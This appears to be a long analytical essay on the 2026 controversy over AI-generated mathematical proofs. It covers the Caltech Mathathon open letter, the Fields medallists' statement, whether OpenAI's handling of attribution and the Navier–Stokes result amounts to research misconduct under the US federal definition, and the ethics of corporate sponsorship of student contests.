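The complaint about rushed announcements has good support, including in OpenAI's October release. The prediction about fertile ground is less certain. Progress on the Navier–Stokes problem continued after it was solved, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had a stronger result within eleven weeks. But they are already experts, and the medallists were at least as worried about students, who traditionally develop their skills on problems that an AI model might now solve first.

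More than 7,200 people had signed the medallists' statement by September 16, according to one of the responses on Proofs and Prompts. The open letter had 771 signatures when the same blog posted it. The medallists may have drawn more support partly because they asked for much less. The open letter asked a small group of students to suspend one event, while the medallists asked AI companies, mathematicians and society as a whole to deal with the problem urgently, without saying how. They don't mention the Mathathon or accuse anyone of research misconduct, although they say that rushed solutions raise "severe attribution and plagiarism questions".

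The two texts also differ on what AI can do. The medallists state in their first sentence that language models can now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". This is hard to reconcile with the letter's doubts about speed. Peter Scholze signed both within days, but people often sign a statement without agreeing with every line. The medallists' argument has held up better because it gets stronger as AI gets faster.

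### Mathematicians who disagreed

Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign. He rejects the premise that understanding is the primary goal. He sees a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, to those who solve problems in order to understand. He thinks this mixture has been good for the subject, and he didn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, including himself, that their temperament is "wrong".

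He expected people to call him pro-AI. OpenAI has given him early and free access to models but has never paid him, and he points out that AI's success has hurt his research. His group in Cambridge was trying to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people prove them. Language models can now prove such theorems without insights from that work, which removed one of the group's main motivations.

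If Gowers is right about the spectrum, mathematicians who mostly love solving problems will find little comfort in the medallists' argument. Those who want to understand a problem can still study a machine's proof, but those who wanted to solve it can no longer be first.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding but rejects the premise that machine-made proofs threaten it. On Proofs and Prompts he argues that the standards for understanding, and even for a valid proof, have changed many times. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and researchers routinely use theorems they haven't digested. On this view, a formally verified machine proof is one more tool.

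This argument is convincing about using theorems, and the example of the Riemann hypothesis supports it. The classification is a weaker precedent for understanding, because mathematicians wrote its parts and presumably understood what they wrote. Nguyen also compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific challenge and now a job for GPS. That comparison doesn't address the medallists' point that mathematicians want more than the answer, since a navigator just wants to know where the ship is.

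M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc at LMU Munich, "completely" agrees that mathematics is about understanding but was dissatisfied with the declaration. He was not surprised that large companies don't share mathematicians' goals, since nobody had a good reason to expect them to. He also disagrees with the medallists about where the blame lies. Universities and journals have rewarded producing papers for decades, and he thinks it strange to "blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient at producing" them. He wanted 25 of the most respected mathematicians to use the occasion to demand a change in what the field rewards. Sanderson's proposal for such a change appeared on Tao's blog about a day later.

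Doğan also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain weak at the rest of mathematics. The 250,000 unreadable pages suggest that in November it was still much worse at explaining than at proving. That could change quickly, and people who count on AI staying bad at explaining may be repeating the open letter's mistake about speed. A good explanation from a model would save students a lot of time, perhaps enough to make a weekend contest workable for some problems, though they would still have to work through it themselves.

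## The accusation of research misconduct

The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* says, "To put it bluntly, AI companies are engaging in research misconduct." Its grounds are that the companies race to announce proofs, explain them poorly, bypass peer review, scoop mathematicians who are close to the same results, and leave other people to check the proofs.

Many mathematicians would agree with most of this list but still hesitate to use the word "misconduct". The term has a fairly exact meaning at American universities, where a finding of misconduct can end a career.

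### The federal definition

The US government's Federal Policy on Research Misconduct, adopted in 2000, defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, carrying out or reviewing research, or in reporting the results. Fabrication is making up data or results. Falsification is manipulating the research, or changing or leaving out data or results, so that the record is inaccurate. Plagiarism is using another person's ideas, processes, results or words without giving appropriate credit.

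To establish research misconduct, an investigator has to show that the person departed significantly from the accepted practices of their field, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The evidence must make this more likely than not. Honest mistakes and differences of opinion don't count as misconduct.

Federal agencies apply the policy through their own regulations. The National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of academic mathematics, uses the same three categories. The Department of Health and Human Services regulation, revised in 2024, covers health research and not mathematics, but it is more explicit on two relevant points. It defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and it excludes disputes over authorship or credit from plagiarism.

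These rules bind people and institutions that receive or apply for federal research money. Many universities extend similar rules to all their research. An AI company that proves theorems at its own expense isn't covered, so a federal agency couldn't make a misconduct finding against OpenAI over those theorems. The definition is still useful, because one can ask whether a university mathematician who did the same things would be guilty of misconduct.

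### The letter's five grounds

Racing to announce a result is not misconduct. Mathematicians have always raced each other, and although haste causes mistakes, the definition of misconduct explicitly excludes honest ones.

Poor exposition is a real failing, but it isn't misconduct either. De Toffoli and Duede quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for each of seven famous problems, as saying it wants proofs because they give "not only certitude, but also understanding". A confusing proof gives less understanding, but it would amount to falsification only if its author had used the confusion to hide a gap. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who became OpenAI's best-known critic in September, apologised for the poor quality of his own AI-assisted papers when he released them that week, and nobody seems to have considered this misconduct.

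The complaint about peer review is even weaker, because mathematicians routinely post preprints long before a referee sees them. Leaving others to check a result can burden them heavily, but it is misconduct only if the author falsely claims to have checked it already.

Scooping is closer to misconduct. If two people prove the same theorem independently, the one who publishes second has no grounds to accuse the first of plagiarism, even if the first knew about the competition and rushed to publish. Mathematicians may think badly of the winner and argue for years about who had which ideas when, but this is a priority dispute. It becomes plagiarism if the winner used the other person's unpublished ideas without saying so.

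So none of the five grounds is research misconduct in the federal sense. Plagiarism could be, but the signatories did not mention it or missing citations anywhere in the letter. They came closest when they predicted that AI companies would "take credit for the effort of talented undergrads". A company that presented a student's proof as its model's work would be committing something very like plagiarism, but the contest hadn't happened yet.

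Their best evidence was in the article they linked to.

### The article behind the link

Scientific American published *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* in early August, about a month before the letter. OpenAI had just released ten results from its model Astra in a paper of nearly 250 pages. Experts who read the paper told the magazine that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

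One of the two is about packing balls into a space of a thousand or more dimensions. OpenAI's paper improves the best estimate of how tightly they can fit. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own. He accused the company of deliberately "running roughshod over the work of others". He said this looked "completely systematic" and pointed to research misconduct.

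The other result is the non-sofic group. It stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge until he and some colleagues studied the proof, whose key step combines ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Fournier-Facio blamed the "big PR machine" rather than OpenAI's mathematicians, who he thought had done their best to attribute these ideas in the paper. OpenAI's press release had said that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, which was hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper. The company later corrected the wording.

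The headline refers to "experts", but Miller is the only person in the article who uses the word "misconduct". Fournier-Facio wanted OpenAI to meet the same academic standards as everyone else, and a month later he was among the first 35 people to sign the open letter.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards "generally expected of human mathematicians". It planned small updates to the paper that week. Miller had not complained about correctness, so that part of the reply did not address the complaint. The claim about standards is fairer, since people who post preprints often hear from someone they forgot to cite and add the reference in the next version.

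That ordinary kind of omission is weak citation, which differs from plagiarism mainly in what the author knew. If Miller is right about the overlap, OpenAI took another person's idea without giving credit, which meets the first half of the definition. The second half requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. Miller's word "deliberate" is hard to support from the paper alone. A language model doesn't keep a record of where it learned an argument, so a proof can contain somebody's idea without anyone at the company deciding to hide the source. Fournier-Facio's remark about the sofic result also suggests that OpenAI's mathematicians were trying to give credit.

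Recklessness is a more plausible charge, and it gets stronger with every release. Melanie Matchett Wood had pointed out missing citations in OpenAI's unit-distance paper in May, so by August the company knew about the risk. OpenAI put the computing cost of all ten results at only $2,000, and it could have afforded to pay a specialist in each subject to look for missing references before the announcement. In October it published hundreds more manuscripts and again left much of the citation work for later. A professor who did this three times in six months, after complaints each time, could expect questions from the university. It is less clear that this would be enough for a finding of misconduct, because OpenAI cited a good deal of earlier work and made corrections.

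### Two groups and one fluid problem

The Navier–Stokes dispute raised the more serious possibility that OpenAI had benefited from ideas in mathematicians' private work. It broke out on September 7 and 8, just as the open letter began to circulate.

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density they can be written

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\,\Delta u+f,$$

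together with the condition that the fluid can't be compressed. Here $u$ is the velocity at each point, $p$ is the pressure, $\nu$ is the viscosity (how strongly the fluid resists flowing) and $f$ is any outside force. Setting $\nu=0$ gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The famous question is whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without bound in a finite time.

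One way to look for a blow-up is to work backwards from a flow whose speed becomes infinite, using the equation to calculate the force $f$ that would produce it. Such a force always exists, but it normally becomes infinite too, which makes the example worthless. The hard part is choosing a flow in which the other terms become enormous and cancel almost perfectly, so that $f$ stays smooth.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed this approach, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. They had found blow-ups with forces that were not smooth. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic extended the method to smooth forces with a lot of help from AI models. By Buckmaster's account, they had a blow-up for the Euler equations on August 15 and checked it in Lean a week later. He said openly that the central ideas were not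 his and that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's researchers heard a rumour on September 1 that two of the Clay Institute's prize problems had been solved. The rumour led them to set their new internal model to work on all the open ones. The model ran as many agents, copies that could run code, search a stored version of the internet and message others in their group. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Two require a proof that the flow always stays smooth, and the other two require an example of a blow-up and permit a smooth force. OpenAI gave the two kinds to separate groups of agents.

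The agents also worked on easier problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours finding a blow-up for the Euler equations without outside force. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the other groups. On September 5, about 88 hours after the start, a group of around 10,000 agents produced a blow-up with a smooth force. The Lean version took 17 more hours.

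The agents wrote roughly 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes alone. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, that would cost $2.6 million, more than all the credits the two AI companies had promised the Mathathon.

OpenAI knew about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work and continued its own. Buckmaster says he emailed one of the company's mathematicians on September 3 to say that he and Alpöge had work in the area and would post it shortly. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who handled the talks, says Alpöge had contacted an OpenAI employee a day earlier. In the company's defence, its researchers thought from the rumours that the problem was already solved, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said they were curious whether their own model could solve it too.

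Buckmaster posted the pair's papers late on September 7, along with his account of how OpenAI had treated them. OpenAI published its own proof about 12 hours later, Quanta Magazine reports.

### Credit for the method

澎湃新闻 complained that OpenAI's September 8 announcement did not mention Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. This is true, and the omission was ungenerous, since the post had room for background such as Newton's second law. But OpenAI's paper does cite work by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, as references 6 to 8. The European Mathematical Society (2026) noted that the solution follows a strategy closely related to theirs.

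The paper on the sofic result had also been more careful than the publicity. The publicity would have misled newspaper readers about who did what, but not a specialist who opened the paper. Plagiarism concerns credit in the research itself, so OpenAI has a good defence on this point.

Córdoba, for his part, told Scientific American that he was "a little bit in shock".

### The offer to Buckmaster

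Bubeck first wrote to Alpöge after the proof was finished. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* describes the message, which Bubeck has confirmed is genuine. He said an internal model had proved the Navier–Stokes result "with very little human input", offered to share everything, and promised the pair "all the academic accolades". He then believed that they had solved Navier–Stokes too.

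He learned in calls with Buckmaster on September 6 that the pair had solved the Euler problem instead. The two men disagree about much of what followed, but less than the headlines suggest. Both sides say that OpenAI offered to let the pair publish first, to recommend them for the prize, and to have Buckmaster write up the Navier–Stokes proof. 澎湃新闻 reports that OpenAI also offered plenty of computing power.

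According to Buckmaster, the condition was that Alpöge's name stay off the paper because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. He says Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship". Bubeck says he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He acknowledges saying it would be simpler if Alpöge weren't an Anthropic employee, but says he was talking about a rewrite of OpenAI's proof. He thought a rival's employee shouldn't author that rewrite. He adds that he didn't know how to give the pair access to OpenAI's internal model without also giving it to Anthropic. He says he couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic because the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models on their Euler proof. Buckmaster describes the collaboration as purely personal.

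By Buckmaster's own account, the paper he would have written alone was about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, not the pair's Euler paper. Neither he nor Alpöge had found OpenAI's proof, so neither had an automatic right to be an author of it. But the offer made one of two equal partners the lead author and excluded the other because of his employer, which was bound to look like an attempt to split them. Bubeck's first message promised the credit to both, which is some evidence that he hadn't set out to split them.

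At the end of the talks, Buckmaster said he would go public if OpenAI released its result as proposed. Bubeck asked him why he would ruin his career, which Buckmaster took as a threat. Bubeck says he had been facing "a litany of slander" and meant that unfounded accusations were risky. He apologised for an "extremely poor choice of words" and says he took them back immediately. Buckmaster says Bubeck also told him that if Buckmaster didn't want him to be nice, he didn't have to be.

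Altman wrote that his team had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout". He had spent much of the weekend talking to them, but apparently wasn't on the calls himself. When TNW reported the dispute, it had not verified either side's account, and no independent inquiry had tested either account.

Buckmaster also says the claim about "very little human input" was untrue, because a whole team had been working on the problem. OpenAI's post describes several human decisions, such as moving agents to the most promising problem and passing ideas between groups. Bubeck replies that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they couldn't have contributed to the mathematics. It seems that people managed the search closely and the agents did the mathematics. The private message was misleading, but the published account corrected it within days.

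### The drafts in Codex

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster asked on the call whether OpenAI's model had access to these sessions or had trained on them. He was told that the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training.

It matters a lot whether anyone at OpenAI knowingly used the drafts. If someone there had read them and told the agents what to try, that would be clear plagiarism, equivalent to a referee stealing an idea from a confidential manuscript. If the drafts had gone into the training data along with those of millions of other users, the model might have picked up the idea without anyone at OpenAI knowing.

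This second route was possible in principle. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on what people type into the personal versions of ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out, and an opt-out applies only to new conversations. It isn't clear which version the pair used or whether they had opted out.

OpenAI's denial became much stronger within about a day. In its September 8 post, the company said that no specific user data was accessed. It said it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, but called this unlikely. On the evening of September 9, it told The New York Times, in a statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months could possibly have affected the system, even through training.

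The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. The earlier one covers everything the pair had ever done with OpenAI's products, and the later one covers only one person's use of one product over two months. Those months include August, when the pair made their main advance, so if the later statement is accurate, it rules out the most worrying possibility. It leaves open their earlier work and anything Alpöge typed. OpenAI would have done better to find this out before it published, because it had known about the Codex sessions since September 6.

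Buckmaster wrote in his first account that he was not accusing anyone of anything. He later said, according to 澎湃新闻, that there was no evidence that OpenAI had used the pair's data, but that the method in its proof and the timing strongly suggested it had.

The method is weaker evidence of a leak than it looks. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public, the agents could search a copy of the internet, and the official problem permits a force in two of its four versions. A company that puts thousands of agents on all four would quite likely try this approach even without a leak. Bubeck also pointed out that OpenAI had solved the unforced Euler problem by a completely different method, and the agents had that solution before they solved Navier–Stokes. However, Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else attacking the prize problem this way, and he didn't think anyone would arrive at the approach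 within days from the problem statement alone. OpenAI admits that the rumours prompted it to start, and both sides accept this as an innocent explanation for the timing.

Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, said that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access. His account is relevant, but it comes from the company. TNW wrote that to settle the question, outsiders would need to know which products and plans the pair used and whether their data was eligible for training, and would need to see the agents' logs.

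Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-wrote the 2019 paper behind the sofic result, had a similar worry. He and a colleague had spent months discussing related problems with ChatGPT. After the August release, he asked two OpenAI researchers whether those chats had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked on the proof. One of them, Mark Sellke, replied in one line that this did not happen, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026). After OpenAI issued a more cautious statement about Buckmaster, Thom concluded that Sellke's reply had been far too broad and, in hindsight, dishonest.

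Thom had turned off training on June 29, but this did not cover his earlier chats. He was also surprised that Astra had taken the same approach as he had, since most researchers preferred another. Like Buckmaster, he doesn't claim to have proof. He asked OpenAI to explain the basis for its denial, but the company had not publicly answered by September 10.

The head of a software company told Axios that all the labs read users' chats and copy their ideas every day. The remark, as Smithsonian Magazine repeats it, includes no evidence. But mathematicians may become more careful even if they don't believe it. Axios called it a "core trust question" whether researchers can safely use these tools on unpublished discoveries, and the rumour alone started a multimillion-dollar effort. Someone with a half-finished proof would sensibly tell fewer people about it, which is bad for mathematics whether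 or not OpenAI did anything wrong.

### Which allegations would be misconduct

The table applies the federal definition as if OpenAI were a university department.

| Allegation | Misconduct if true? | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI used Miller's argument without credit, knowingly or recklessly | Yes, plagiarism | Miller describes a clear overlap, but nobody has shown what OpenAI's staff knew |
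| Staff took the method from Buckmaster and Alpöge's private drafts and hid this | Yes, plagiarism | No direct evidence, and OpenAI denies it |
| The model learned from users' drafts without anyone's knowledge | Probably not, unless the company ignored a known risk | OpenAI denies it for Buckmaster's recent Codex prompts, but has not answered Thom publicly |
| OpenAI used Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy without credit | Yes, plagiarism | The paper cites them |
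| Bubeck wanted Alpöge left off a paper | Probably not, since this is an authorship dispute | The two sides disagree about which paper he meant |
| Bubeck threatened Buckmaster's career | No, though it would be serious wrongdoing of another kind | Bubeck admits the remark but denies that it was a threat |
| OpenAI raced to finish after hearing about rivals | No | OpenAI admits that rumours prompted its effort |

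The signatories accused "AI companies" in general of research misconduct, but the article they cited is only about OpenAI, and they offered no evidence of plagiarism by Anthropic. They had a reasonable case that one company was careless about credit, and they could have made it in a paragraph about Miller's complaint.

A university that received Miller's complaint would normally appoint a committee, secure the records and interview the people involved. OpenAI has no comparable duty to let outsiders investigate. Miller, Thom and Buckmaster can compare the published proofs with their own work, but only OpenAI can check what its models were trained on.

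## Company sponsorship and the interests of students

The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* also objected to the $2 million in AI credits. It said the gift would give AI companies more power over mathematics and promote a way of doing research that most mathematicians could never afford, and that the contest exploited the students who entered it. These complaints are largely independent. A charity with nothing to sell could still hand out computing that most mathematicians can't afford, and a sponsor with no influence over a contest could still treat the contestants badly.

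### Control of the contest

A sponsor controls a contest if it can choose the contestants, the problems or the winners. There is little sign that Anthropic or OpenAI had this power. The organisers wrote on the Caltech Mathathon home page that leading mathematicians would do the judging, and they mentioned no role for sponsors in any decision. Sponsors can also have informal influence. The organisers had promised extra credits to the teams that advanced, so they had a reason to keep the companies happy.

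The restriction on the credits probably mattered more than any private pressure. Teams could spend them only on the sponsors' models, so the sponsors could ensure that everyone used their products without having a seat on the judging panel.

The signatories doubted that contestants would learn to think critically about the companies and their tools. They may have been too pessimistic about the tools, since a team whose model kept giving confident but wrong answers all weekend would learn a good deal about its limits. But it is harder for contestants to learn to think critically about the companies when those companies are paying for the event.

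Companies have sponsored mathematics before. On its website, the Mathematical Association of America, which runs the Putnam competition for undergraduates, lists the trading firms Jane Street and Citadel among its largest sponsors and Amazon AI a little further down. The trading firms presumably want to recruit good mathematicians. Every good proof in the Mathathon would have advertised the model that helped to find it, whereas Putnam answers don't advertise a trading firm's product because contestants don't use one to answer the questions.

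### Publicity and credit

The signatories predicted that the companies would take credit for the students' work and care only "whether Claude or ChatGPT proved the most flashy result". Publicity is a normal reason to sponsor a contest, though "only" is an overstatement. American schools provide a similar case. After the Trump administration launched the Presidential AI Challenge, Microsoft announced $1.25 million in grants for participating teachers, and Amazon offered coaching and classroom tools. CalMatters (2026) discussed these pledges under the heading "It's for sure a marketing move".

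Marketing can be honest. If Anthropic had announced that four students used Claude to prove a theorem, and named them, the company would have benefited without taking anything from the students. The announcement would have been unfair if it had left the students out or credited the model with choosing the problem and approach.

Deciding who gets credit can be awkward when the companies involved are rivals. According to 澎湃新闻, Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI offered him first authorship of its Navier–Stokes paper on condition that he leave out Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says he made the offer because he wanted to help Buckmaster. A Mathathon team that used both sponsors' models could have faced similar pressure over which model to name. News reports could also have left out students who were the sole authors of their paper, which would have been annoying,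 though a graduate admissions committee will care more about the paper.

Sponsorship can also affect what people conclude from research. The best evidence comes from medicine. In a 2017 Cochrane review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared studies of drugs and medical devices with and without industry funding. The industry-funded studies reported favourable results about 27% more often and favourable conclusions about 34% more often. So if 50 of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of 100 industry-funded ones would. The industry-funded studies did no worse on most standard checks for bias, which makes the problem hard to spot in a single paper. A company can, for example, compare its drug with a weak alternative or leave disappointing results unpublished.

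This applies poorly to theorems, because a sponsor can't make a false proof correct, and Lean checks a formal proof the same way whoever paid for it. But the organisers wanted to study how useful AI is to mathematicians, and it applies much better to claims about that. They planned prizes for the most promising results, and their home page didn't mention recording failures. A report on the weekend could easily have described five impressive proofs and left out the 95 teams that got nowhere, without anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI asking for this.

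The field needed independent evidence. Daniel Spielman, one of the mathematicians who set AI the ten research problems in February, told Scientific American that people at the companies making language models write almost all the papers about using them. He said this "comes across as a bit of an advertisement". A student contest that published its failures would have been a welcome change, even if a company had supplied the credits.

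### Dependence on a supplier

A university comes to depend on a company more slowly than the company gains publicity. In February 2025 California State University, the state's biggest public university system, agreed to bring an educational version of ChatGPT to its 23 campuses. A little over a year later, according to *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), more than 1,600 faculty, students and alumni had signed a petition against renewing the contract. A university that has built its teaching around one company's product may find it hard to stop using it, even if many of its faculty and students want it to.

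A weekend contest creates much less dependence. A student can switch to another company's model in minutes, and a team that had used both sponsors' models would be well placed to compare them. The greater danger is that students learn to do research that costs $500 an hour and then can't afford to continue. The six-month second round would have delayed this problem for the teams that advanced.

People may also hesitate to criticise a company they might need later. Scientific American reports that start-ups using AI for mathematics have recruited several well-known mathematicians. A student who hopes for such a job has a reason to keep quiet. According to 澎湃新闻, Buckmaster said that he and others were afraid of OpenAI and that it was frightening to take on a company worth a trillion dollars. An undergraduate who relies on a company's credits would probably feel less free to complain than an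 established mathematician like him.

One remedy is to put a nonprofit between the company and the contestants. In *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, Terence Tao announced a contest with computing and technical support from the SAIR Foundation, which later also backed the redesigned Mathathon. A foundation has no reason to care which company's model does best. It still has to get the computing from somewhere, so this arrangement reduces the dependence on companies but doesn't end it.

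### What $20,000 each would cost

The signatories wrote that there is no reasonable future in which every research mathematician receives $20,000 in credits "to prove a result". They are right that this would cost too much. In the early 2020s, the mathematics division of the US National Science Foundation had a budget of roughly $240 million a year for grants, institutes and training. At $20,000 each, that entire budget would cover about 12,000 people. The number of research mathematicians in the world is uncertain, but it is certainly higher than 12,000.

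According to Proofs and Prompts, 7,000 people had signed the Fields medallists' declaration by September 18. They are a convenient sample, but some may not be research mathematicians and many live outside the United States, so the comparison with an American budget only gives a sense of scale.

A team's budget for a weekend is also a poor guide to what it costs to prove a theorem. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 per result. If that is right and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each problem OpenAI solved in its October release cost about $1,100 to $10,800.

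| What each person gets | Cost per person | Cost for 7,000 people | Share of $240 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt at a problem, low estimate | $100 | $0.7 million | 0.3% |
| One attempt, high estimate | $1,000 | $7 million | 3% |
| One solved problem, counting failures, high estimate | $10,800 | $76 million | 32% |
| One Mathathon team's credits | $20,000 | $140 million | 58% |

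Public funders could fund a serious attempt for everyone, but guaranteeing everyone a theorem would take a large part of their budgets. Outside mathematicians also can't use the model behind these estimates, and a weaker model would fail more often. However, a specialist would probably choose problems better than a company working through a list of 4,000.

The inequality between the AI companies and everyone else is much larger than any created by giving a student $20,000 in credits. OpenAI probably used more computing power on the Navier–Stokes problem alone than all hundred Mathathon teams could have bought together. 澎湃新闻 warns that a laboratory can spend tens of millions of dollars to overtake the researchers who first found a promising approach, which gives those researchers a reason to keep their ideas secret.

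### Who would have gained access

The credits would have let some students experiment with AI at a scale they could not have afforded. Very few undergraduates, and not many professors at poorer universities, have $20,000 to spend on a mathematics problem. If only AI companies' employees can experiment at this scale, everyone else has to rely on what the companies publish. This is a strong argument for accepting donated credits, and the signatories did not answer it.

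It is less convincing as a defence of this particular contest, because the organisers were looking for "the top math talent worldwide" and the strongest applicants would often have come from universities that already had money. Dividing the $2 million equally among the roughly 2,000 people who applied to compete or judge would have given each person $1,000, enough for at least one attempt even at the high estimate in the table.

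Ordinary access is much cheaper than the credits offered at the Mathathon. Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* reports that California State University paid OpenAI $17 million for unlimited use of its educational ChatGPT. The system has more than 460,000 students, so the deal cost less than $40 each. The same money would have bought Mathathon-sized credits for 850 people. A campus subscription doesn't let a student run hundreds of copies of a model at once, but most students who want to explore a question don't need that. Organisers who cared mainly about access could have asked the companies for many small grants that students could use from home.

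### Whether the contest exploited students

Exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them, which can happen even when they agree and gain something, as with a worker who accepts very low pay because nothing else is available. So the applicants' enthusiasm doesn't rule out exploitation.

The $20,000 in credits doesn't count as pay, because the credits were tools for the work. A laboratory that gives a researcher an expensive microscope can't deduct its price from the researcher's wages. Four students working the full 40 hours would put in 160 hours, worth $4,800 at $30 an hour, and apart from any prize they would leave with only what they had learned and proved. That is a fair exchange for a hobby or a competition, and students accept similar terms at ordinary hackathons. It would be much less fair if a sponsor could announce the proof as its own model's achievement.

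The students were also under little pressure, because nobody needed the Mathathon to get a degree and anyone could leave after an hour. "Exploits" therefore seems too strong a word for the contest as planned, although the organisers had not settled the terms that mattered most.

### Damage to a career

The signatories warned that joining an event so closely tied to Anthropic and OpenAI "could plausibly" hurt a participant's reputation. Some of the possible harm would have come from the event itself rather than its ties to the companies. A student who announced a famous result under their own name, then had to retract it a week later, would be embarrassed whatever people thought of AI. A team that scooped a doctoral student might later have that student as a colleague or referee. The organisers could have reduced both risks by making teams wait before announcing results.

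The rest of the harm would have come from mathematicians who disapproved of the sponsors. Some did disapprove, and in October AHM urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI altogether. But AHM did not suggest punishing anyone, let alone undergraduates, and mathematicians are clearly divided. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied to the medallists that their objections "will not age well". Timothy Gowers has accepted free access to OpenAI's models, and nine prominent mathematicians agreed to advise AI companies.

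A disapproving minority could still hurt some students' applications. Suppose one mathematician in ten would hold taking part in the Mathathon against an applicant, and five mathematicians chosen at random read each application to a graduate programme. The chance that at least one of them disapproves is $1-0.9^5$, or about 41%. One sceptical reader seldom decides the outcome, and another might be impressed that the applicant took part. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the example shows why a cautious student might worry even if most mathematicians didn't mind.

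Other mathematicians could fairly think less of a team that published a proof it didn't understand and ignored the people already working on the problem. But it would be unfair to penalise a 19-year-old merely for using a company's credits when senior mathematicians take free access or jobs from the same companies.

### What students can judge for themselves

Most university students are adults, and they make riskier decisions than this one, such as starting a PhD in mathematics. Sinclair, who defends casual curiosity, argues that free inquiry needs neither "the leave of a mandarin class of caretakers" nor a corporation's endorsement. Experts can guide other people, he writes, but their knowledge "gives us no title to the territory". On this view, professors may warn students about a contest but have no authority to decide whether students should be curious about it.

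In their reply to the letter, as reported by 凤凰网, the organisers also put young people's hopes first. A student who found the summer's AI results discouraging might well prefer spending a weekend trying the models to hearing another warning about them.

Students can decide for themselves whether the weekend is worth their time, whether they mind helping to advertise Claude, and how much they care what strangers think. To decide well, they would need to know that many mathematicians objected, who could announce their results, and what the sponsors could do with their prompts. They could learn about the objections from the letter, and the organisers should have told them the rest before anyone applied.

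Participants can choose to risk releasing an unchecked proof, but they can't make that choice for the people who then have to check it. Those people had every right to object to the added work, and this is a reason to demand better rules about publication. But the signatories' concern for the participants themselves justified little more than a clear warning.

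## Reaction at Caltech and the redesigned competition

At Caltech, the dispute was mostly between the undergraduates who were organising the contest and the PhD students who had started the open letter.

PhD students have to prove something new to graduate, usually on one narrow topic over several years, so a stranger's weekend result can spoil a thesis. Undergraduates seldom have a project like that to protect, and might hope to get a first paper out of the contest. This difference probably explains much of the split between the two groups, but undergraduates could sign the letter too, and it is unclear how many did.

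At least two professors took part. Antoine Song signed the letter, and Sergei Gukov, who works on mathematics and theoretical physics, helped get the two sides talking. Their colleagues' views are not known.

Caltech's administration seems to have made no public statement about the dispute. Its silence isn't evidence of approval or disapproval, since administrators may have spoken to the students privately or seen no need to get involved. The organisers listed a Caltech email address on the Caltech Mathathon home page and planned to use the campus, but student clubs regularly do both, so neither shows that the administration backed the event.

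On October 7, Caltech (2026) announced an AI platform for mathematicians, built with the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM). Caltech describes it as a tool for organising mathematical work without losing track of the more human side of the subject. Gukov appears to be one of the people behind it. Caltech therefore supports at least some uses of AI in mathematics, but this doesn't establish its view of the Mathathon.

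### How the two sides came to an agreement

Quanta Magazine reports that Gukov and Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), got the organisers and some of the signatories talking around the time OpenAI withdrew. The critics had already made private suggestions, with poor results, so it probably helped that both sides could trust the new go-betweens, neither of whom could easily be dismissed as an opponent or promoter of AI. Gukov had been applying machine learning to problems about knots for years. Tao wrote that he was proud to be one of the first 25 signatories of the medallists' declaration, and he is also one of the best-known users of AI in mathematics.

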